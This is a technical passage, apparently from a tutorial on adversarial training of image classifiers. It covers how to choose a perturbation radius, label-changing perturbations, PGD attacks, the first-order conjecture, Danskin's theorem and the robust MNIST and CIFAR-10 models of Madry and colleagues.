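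Part of the disagreement comes from differences between attacks. In a second test from the 2026 paper, ten people looked at images from four attacks, all at a radius of 16/255, and picked out the half that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. The radius limits the size of a change but not its pattern, and some patterns are much easier to see.

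In adversarial training, whether a perturbation is visible matters less than whether it changes the correct label. A model should still recognise a cat in a picture covered with visible speckle. The method goes wrong when the perturbed picture no longer shows a cat, because the model is still trained to label it "cat".

### Label changes at the standard radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such cases on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks that serves as the standard test, their best model correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images and misclassified the other 2,629. GPT-4 and three members of the research team then sorted the attacked versions of these 2,629 images into the ten classes, rating their confidence as low or high. The three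 team members later classified the originals too.

The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. They call 39% of these deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. They call the rest ambiguous, meaning that no object was clear.

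To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, the researchers assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right. Adding the raters' average on the other 2,629 gives 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the paper predicts for models trained with unlimited computing power. Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, which raises the model's score to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%.

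Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from one research team are a small sample. The 90.46% figure doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks, because the attacks targeted the network and the raters never saw the other 7,371 images. The attack didn't cause all of the human errors, since the raters also misclassified some of the original images.

The rise to 79.49% needs particular care in interpreting because the raters examined only images that the model had misclassified, and removing those could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 "correct" images may also have changed class, in which case the model's prediction of the original label was wrong. The study was not designed to find such images.

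*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides more evidence of label changes at 8/255. Attacks on a defence that Fort had co-designed made the model label a house "road" and a sea "mountain". A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the model. Two images and one audience's answers show little about how often this happens, but they add evidence from different raters.

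The problem can affect training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that a ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still use the label "horse" for it.

### Excessive invariance

If the ball around an image contains pictures of another class, training teaches the model to ignore the difference. Jacobsen and colleagues described this effect in 2019. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied it further in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), where they define an invariance adversarial example as a change within the ball that alters the class people see but not the model's answer. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "3" is useless even though no perturbation changes its answer.

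Tramèr and colleagues built such examples from MNIST digits. For each test digit, an algorithm rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to find the closest match, then moved the test digit's pixels towards it by at most ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

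| Method | Labels changed at ε = 0.3 | Labels changed at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 21% | 37% |
| Editing by hand | 26% | 88% |

They then ran several models on the algorithm's successful examples. At 0.3, an undefended network gave the new, correct label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never did. The number of images was small, but the pattern held when they trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii matched people's labels less often, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Robustness to ordinary attacks mostly stops at the training radius, but the added vulnerability to label-changing edits extends beyond it. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to such edits of 0.3 or more.

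Mathematical proofs of robustness don't avoid the problem, because even a correct proof assumes that the original label still applies after the change. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2019 that their model was at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered at that radius, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only about 60% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

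A model trained with too large a radius can still score well on an ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues give a made-up example in which the real feature, worth +0.5 or −0.5, determines the class. A spurious feature, worth +1 or −1, matches the class almost always in a tidied dataset but little more often than chance outside it. With ε = 0.99, an attacker can reverse the sign of the real feature but not of the spurious one. Training at this radius therefore favours a model that uses only the spurious feature, and that model has high robust accuracy on a test set from the same tidied data. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is somewhat like the spurious feature, because it helps to predict whether a digit is an 8.

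Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, the only dataset on which models of the time withstood large perturbations. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite examples at radii larger than the customary ones. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, noise of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10, and 32/255 is enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Researchers have nevertheless trained some defences at 32/255. Later findings by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that 8/255 is already too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

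### Radii and sets that depend on the image

A single radius suits some images better than others. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that moves image x into another class for a human observer. A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball around x with a radius larger than ε*(x) must misclassify that changed image. If the model is robust only up to ε*(x), it may still fail on harmless changes farther away. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to confuse than others, and chose to turn 1s into 7s or 4s because the results were more convincing.

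Finding ε*(x) for every training image would take a lot of human labelling, and no formula can replace that labelling in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task.

Redgrave and Czajka use a rougher substitute. They mark the pixels that matter for the class and forbid the training attack to touch them. If M(x) is a map with 1 at each important value and 0 elsewhere, the perturbation set is

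$$S_M(x)=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i=0 \ \text{wherever } M_i(x)=1\}.$$

A person can draw the map, or a trained network can supply it. In the automatic version, the map contains the smallest set of values that account for half of the gradient's magnitude. An earlier method, PART, does nearly the opposite by reducing the radius for unimportant pixels and leaving the important ones open to attack. Redgrave and Czajka tested both on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack allowed to change every pixel.

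| Network | Training set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full ball | 74.4% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0% | 70.3% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Important pixels fixed | 82.3% | 72.4% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34 | Full ball | 83.9% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5% | 68.7% | 33.8% |
| WideResNet-34 | Important pixels fixed | 86.1% | 75.7% | 36.5% |

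Holding the important pixels fixed improved every score on the smaller network, ResNet-18. On the larger network, it lowered the score by nine points at 8/255, the radius most papers report. Two nearly opposite rules both helped ResNet-18, which suggests that some of the gain came from weakening the training attack rather than from choosing the right pixels. The experiments didn't include a human check of whether the restricted attacks preserved the label.

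*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) adapts the radius during training to correct attack steps that fail to raise the loss. Its attack takes one step in the model's internal representation of the input. If the loss is lower after the step, the method divides ε by ten and tries again. This check cannot detect a changed label, because a label-changing attack normally raises the loss.

### A procedure for choosing a radius

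The following procedure combines the precautions these studies suggest. It tests whether perturbations preserve the label, and also requires them to be invisible if the application needs that.

1. Compute half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, after checking for labelling errors. Exclude radii above it, then pick several candidates below, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16/255.
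2. Attack a random sample of images at each candidate radius. Use a model that already has some robustness, since Bartoldson and colleagues report earlier findings that attacks on such models fool people more easily. Add some edits by hand, which changed far more MNIST labels at 0.4 than the algorithm did. Random noise is not an adequate test.
3. Measure every finished image against its original. Fort found an attack that started each of its 20 rounds from the previous round's output, so that a nominal limit of 8/255 allowed changes of up to 160/255.
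4. Mix the attacked images with unmodified ones and show them to several raters from outside the project. Let the raters choose any class or "unclear", and record their confidence. Include images that the model classifies correctly as well as those it gets wrong. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images.
5. For each radius, compare the rate of changed or unclear labels with the rate for unmodified images. Set the acceptable difference in advance and choose the largest radius that meets it. Check each class separately, and use a smaller radius for classes that fail.
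6. After training, repeat the check with attacks on the new model, and report its accuracy at several smaller radii as well.

The sample needs to be large enough for the chosen tolerance. If raters find no changed labels among 300 randomly chosen images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With 25 images, it could be as high as about 11%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used 25 images per difficulty level and six raters, who stayed above 93% accuracy throughout. That is enough to show that an attack leaves most images recognisable, but it could easily miss a problem affecting 7% of images, the share of test images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

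## Generating the training attacks with projected gradient descent

Once the trainer has fixed the norm and radius, each weight update requires an approximate solution to the inner problem for every image in the batch. Mądry and colleagues find one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to taking small FGSM steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The method is called descent even though the attacker wants to raise the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

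### The procedure

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a step size α and a fixed set of weights, the attack works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of the original image, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Raise each pixel by α if its gradient is positive and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
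4. Project back to the ball: if a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, move it to the nearest value that does not.
5. Clip each pixel to the valid range, such as 0 to 255.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 the chosen number of times and return the final image.

In symbols, with x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the image after t steps,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y))\big),$$

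where Π carries out the projection and the clipping. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image.

### Two pixels worked by hand

In an example with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel with an original value of 120 can range from 112 to 128. For a pixel with an original value of 3, the ball extends down to −5, but negative values are invalid, so the pixel can only range from 0 to 11. The random start in this example adds 5 to the first pixel and subtracts 2 from the second.

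| Stage | Pixel with original value 120 | Pixel with original value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 125 (+5) | 1 (−2) |
| Step 1 | Gradient positive: 127 (+7) | Gradient negative: −1, clipped to 0 (−3) |
| Step 2 | Gradient positive: 129, projected to 128 (+8) | Gradient negative: −2, clipped to 0 (−3) |
| Step 3 | Gradient negative: 126 (+6) | Gradient positive: 2 (−1) |

The signs change at step 3 because each pixel's gradient depends on the whole image, which the earlier steps have changed. FGSM computes only one gradient, so it cannot account for such changes.

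The number of steps limits how far PGD can move a pixel. The ball is 16 wide, from −8 to +8, but seven steps of 2 cover only 14. A pixel that starts at −8 can therefore reach only +6, even if its gradient is positive at every step. If every perturbation in the range gives a valid pixel value, the random start falls below −6 one time in eight, and the pixel then cannot reach +8. Ten steps can cover 20, which is enough to cross the ball from any start.

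### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps on CIFAR-10 and forty on MNIST.

| Setting | MNIST (pixels from 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 (pixels from 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.3 | 8 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2 |
| Steps | 40 | 7 |
| Greatest distance a pixel can travel | 0.4 | 14 |
| Full width of the ball | 0.6 | 16 |

The MNIST attack can't cross the full width either, but it rarely has to, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A black pixel can only range from 0 to 0.3, which takes 30 steps to cross.

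Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with seven steps therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with forty steps takes about 41 times as much. The trainer wants the fewest steps that still approximate the worst case well.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far the loss inside the ball departs from a linear prediction based on the gradient at the original image, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In networks trained with one or two PGD steps, the gap was on the order of 10. With four or more steps, it fell to the order of 0.1, so the loss was close to linear. A nearly linear loss is easy to attack well, for the same reason that the linear classifier worked by hand earlier was. Training with a single step can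 also collapse suddenly.

More steps make the attack stronger, with diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the gradient attacks in AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and dropped one of its four attacks, and measured accuracy rose by only about 0.5 percentage points.

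The step size is a compromise, since large steps explore the ball quickly and small ones settle more precisely on a maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on much easier problems. They compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. The most effective version of PGD usually combined a step of ε/4, the ratio Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Croce and Hein's own variant, which starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, lowered the average to 54.00%, so an attack with a well-chosen fixed step is only slightly weaker on average.

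Restarting the attack from several random points and keeping the worst result makes it stronger in testing. On MNIST, twenty restarts of the forty-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, while a single run of 100 steps lowered it only to 91.8%. Mądry and colleagues did not use restarts in training, because each image already gets a new random start on every pass through the dataset.

The attack usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that the trainer minimises. Croce and Hein describe how this can fail. Let z be the scores that the network computes for the classes before it turns them into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

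$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class y, then p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term in the gradient is nearly zero. PGD can still use a tiny gradient because it needs only the sign, but computers round very small numbers to zero, and a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero does not move. On one CIFAR-10 model, almost every pixel value had a gradient of exactly zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of the model's answers, made the attack work again.

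An alternative to cross-entropy is the Carlini–Wagner loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Mądry and colleagues found it slightly less effective on their networks, so they kept cross-entropy.

### The loss inside the ball

PGD can end at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss although a point with higher loss may exist elsewhere. For example, the score of the earlier model with one input and one ReLU peaks at x = 0.1. If the attacker can move x anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, PGD moves left from any start below 0.1 to −0.4, where the model is still correct, and right from any start above 0.1 to 0.4, where the model errs. A uniformly random start lies above 0.1 with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. One run therefore misses the adversarial example 62.5% of the time, while ten independent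 runs all miss it 0.9% of the time.

If real networks behaved like this, the result of a training attack would depend heavily on luck. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, starting from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The adversarially trained networks ended with much lower losses than the ordinary ones.

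The runs did not all end at the same maximum. The ℓ2 distances between the maxima were close to those expected between random points in the ball, about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at this radius, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that relied only on that gradient would have missed them.

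The ball thus contains many separate maxima of similar height. For training, it matters little which one PGD reaches, as long as the loss there is close to the worst case. However, five images are a small sample, and similar losses can produce different outcomes. If an image's worst-case loss is close to the point where the model's prediction changes, a small difference between two maxima determines whether the attack succeeds. This would explain why restarts lower measured accuracy by a few points even though the final losses are similar.

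Theory only partly explains the clustering. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, and that the local maxima are more concentrated when the inputs are scaled down. But the analysis covers only networks with random weights, at the very beginning of training.

### The difficulty of an exact solution

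Clustered maxima are reassuring only if no much higher maximum lies elsewhere in the ball, and checking that is hard in general. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, note that finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Fixing the radius doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a fast way to decide whether a ball of a given radius contains an adversarial example could be used to find the smallest change by trying different radii.

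Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, show how to search exactly. They treat each ReLU as a switch that is either off or on. Suppose a ReLU has input z, known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output h. The following constraints describe it completely, with a equal to 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le u\,a,\quad h \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

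Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. Once every a has a value, the network is linear and a standard solver finds the worst point exactly. In the one-ReLU example, the lowest score is 0.8 when a = 0 and −0.3 when a = 1, so the point that scores −0.3 is the adversarial example.

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ such cases. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number by proving that many ReLUs cannot switch within the ball. In a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, only about 55 per image could switch, and the search took 3.7 seconds per image on average. At that rate, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about two and a half days, and training needs many passes. For a PGD-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, the search took 136 seconds per image and reached its 20-minute limit without an answer on some images.

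NP-hardness concerns the worst possible networks, and typical ones may be much easier to attack. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely, 2020) proves that for most ReLU networks with random weights and layers that get narrower, gradient descent with small enough steps finds an adversarial example near most inputs. But finding any adversarial example in an untrained network is easier than finding the worst one in a network trained to have few.

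### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of the loss. The clustering of the maxima is the main evidence for the conjecture that no such attack will do much better than PGD. If Mądry and colleagues are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, and they believed that this included all approaches known at the time. They pointed out that most optimisation in machine learning also uses first-order methods.

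They also acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value". In his talk slides, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry calls this the key caveat. He notes that the group had verified its attacks only with first-order methods, and that much better maxima might exist that these methods cannot easily reach.

The group published two trained networks, in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and invited others to test the claim by attacking them. It ranked the submitted attacks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the group's networks. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

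| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Best attack submitted | 88.00% (2021) | 44.71% (2018) |

The conjecture has held up well on these two networks. In nearly four years of submissions, the best attack on MNIST lowered accuracy 1.6 points further than PGD with restarts, and the best on CIFAR-10 lowered it 1.2 points further. A single run of PGD was less reliable, overstating accuracy by 4.5 points on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10.

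The MNIST results also support the caveat, since the gradient-based attacks evidently missed some adversarial examples that random search could find. The strongest single attack within AutoAttack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. It left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient-based attack. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was by far the weakest of the four attacks, leaving 53.10% accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the same ordering for a more recent adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

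On the small PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1, PGD produced errors on 9.03% of the MNIST test images. Exact search found that the true figure was 9.74%, so PGD missed 71 of the 974 vulnerable images. In experiments on networks trained by a different method, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was almost at the edge of the ball. They had expected this, because fewer random starts then lead to an adversarial example.

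In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for isolated maxima in larger adversarially trained networks. They first ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, then tried to prove that the images on which every attack failed were safe. For the images still undecided, they searched systematically through the on–off patterns of the ReLUs for adversarial examples.

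| Network | Correct without attack | Gradient attacks and AutoAttack succeeded | Proved safe | Undecided | Broken by systematic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller (radius 0.3) | 9,794 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST, larger (radius 0.3) | 9,633 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 (radius 2/255) | 6,314 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |

Isolated maxima therefore exist, and even 500 restarts can miss them. They hardly matter on the smaller MNIST network, where the earlier attacks overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.47 points. On the other two networks, the systematic search found few new adversarial examples but left most of the undecided images unresolved, so the overstatement could be as large as 6 points on the larger MNIST network and 12 points on the CIFAR-10 network.

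The gap between PGD and stronger attacks also seems to widen when there are many classes. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues to 27.6%, from the 33.38% originally reported. Much of the drop came from targeting particular wrong classes. One of Croce and Hein's attacks reduced accuracy to 32.0% when any wrong class counted as a success, and to 27.7% when it targeted each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. They used only 1,000 images, so sampling error could account for two or three points of the gap from the originally reported accuracy.

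The conjecture holds much less well for networks trained in other ways. A CIFAR-10 network from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), trained with a one-step attack, had 51.31% accuracy under fifty-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Among the published defences that Croce and Hein tested, one had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. Its accuracy was 69.62% under their improved version of PGD, which still maximizes the cross-entropy loss, but 26.93% under AutoAttack.

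## Updating the weights: gradients, losses and the first results

Once PGD has produced an attacked copy of every image in the batch, the trainer uses the copies as ordinary training data. One update of PGD adversarial training takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
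4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

The earlier example of a linear classifier shows how this differs from ordinary training. Its weights were (2, −1, 0.5), its input was (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), and the worst input at ε = 0.3 was (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The table gives the result of one update with a learning rate of 1, computed at the original input and at the worst input.

| Gradient computed at | New weights | Score on original input | Worst-case score | Worst-case loss |
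|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.718 |
| Original input | (2.13, −0.95, 0.61) | 1.12 | 0.01 | 0.686 |
| Attacked input | (2.10, −0.74, 0.55) | 1.12 | 0.10 | 0.643 |

The two updates help equally on the original input. The update at the attacked input helps more against the attacker because it shrinks the second weight, which the attacker had exploited by raising the second input to 0.5.

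### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the attack as a constant. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so after the update the attacker would choose a different one. A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore this. Write the worst-case loss on one image as

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

and let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously with θ and δ. If the weights start to move in a direction h, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

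$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

When only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L with respect to the weights, evaluated at x + δ*. If the weights change slightly, any resulting change in the best perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss, so holding δ* fixed gives the correct gradient. The linear example meets all these conditions.

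Danskin's theorem assumes a loss without kinks, but ReLUs have a kink at zero, and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values, also have kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a more general version of the theorem covers functions with kinks, but still requires at least one perturbation that truly maximises the loss. A perturbation that doesn't maximise it can give a gradient of zero and stop training. For instance, the hinge loss is exactly zero for any input classified with enough margin, so an attack that ends on such an input leaves the weights unchanged, even if another perturbation in the ball causes an error.

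PGD finds only local maxima, so this condition fails too. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it. The update therefore lowers the worst-case loss over that region, but not necessarily over all of S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its results against the kind of perturbation used in training.

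### When the update makes things worse

Even with a perfect attack, a step along the negative gradient may not lower the worst-case loss, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary from Danskin's theorem that any nonzero negative gradient at a maximiser is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. Mądry and colleagues proved that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference fails when several perturbations tie for the maximum, because the worst-case loss can then have a kink.

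The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), by one of Latorre's co-authors, give a one-line counterexample. If the loss is θδ and δ ranges from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent moves θ below 0, which increases the worst-case loss.

In that example θ = 0 was already the best value. With two weights, the same mistake can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A trainer who finds only A and uses a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). To first order, the loss at A falls by 0.5, but the loss at B rises by 0.1, and so does the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate reduces the rise but doesn't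 remove it. A small step in the direction (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples instead of one, which requires running several attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as searching for the best weighted combination of these examples' gradients. In the two-weight example, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and stepping in the opposite direction gives the steepest descent.

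How much this matters in practice is unclear. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. If the loss at B had started 0.05 below the loss at A, the step above would still have raised the worst-case loss by 0.05. Near-ties also seem common. In his talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points reach clearly different perturbations with similar losses, as Madry and colleagues had found.

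On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales values using batch averages) gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and trained more stably. PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most practitioners use, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concedes in slides that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The results of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this, since the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

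Other work finds different difficulties with the outer problem. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat training as a game in which attacker and defender take turns playing their best reply. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. According to *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, adversarial training also produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum. The paper proposes an optimiser that limits how much each image contributes to the batch gradient.

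### The first trained models

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The table gives each network's accuracy at its training radius.

| Test images | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack built on an independently trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

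The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the MNIST network scored 99.2% on unmodified images and 6.4% under FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later models have far exceeded it.

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(ax − b) for each pixel x, so it outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. If a pixel starts more than ε below the threshold, the attacker cannot change the filter's output there. This is close to the rounding trick that makes a large radius tolerable on MNIST, and the network learned it without having it built in. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand and skipped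 adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

### Why robust networks need to be larger

To test the effect of network size, Madry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
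|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unmodified | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under attack. With ordinary training, the same change added 2.5 points of clean accuracy, so the narrow network was short of capacity mainly when it had to be robust. The FGSM rows show that extra width does not make up for a weak training attack. Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images better than unmodified ones, a sign that they had learned to recognise traces of the attack, and neither resisted PGD at all.

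A robust classifier has to separate the balls around the data points, not only the points themselves. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares drawn around them. In that case the boundary has to bend, which takes a larger network.

Under PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks learned to give the same class for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. The training objective explains this collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attacker can raise it. An accurate but fragile network that gives the correct class a probability of 1% under attack has a loss of 4.6. If a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, the constant answer is therefore the better solution to the min-max problem. A training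 loss stuck near 2.3 on a ten-class task suggests that the network is too small for the chosen radius.

Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images and were harder to fool with attacks built against other networks. Seven-step PGD images built against one ordinarily trained wide network reduced an independently trained copy to 0.0% accuracy. When both wide networks were trained with PGD, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 64.2%.

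### TRADES

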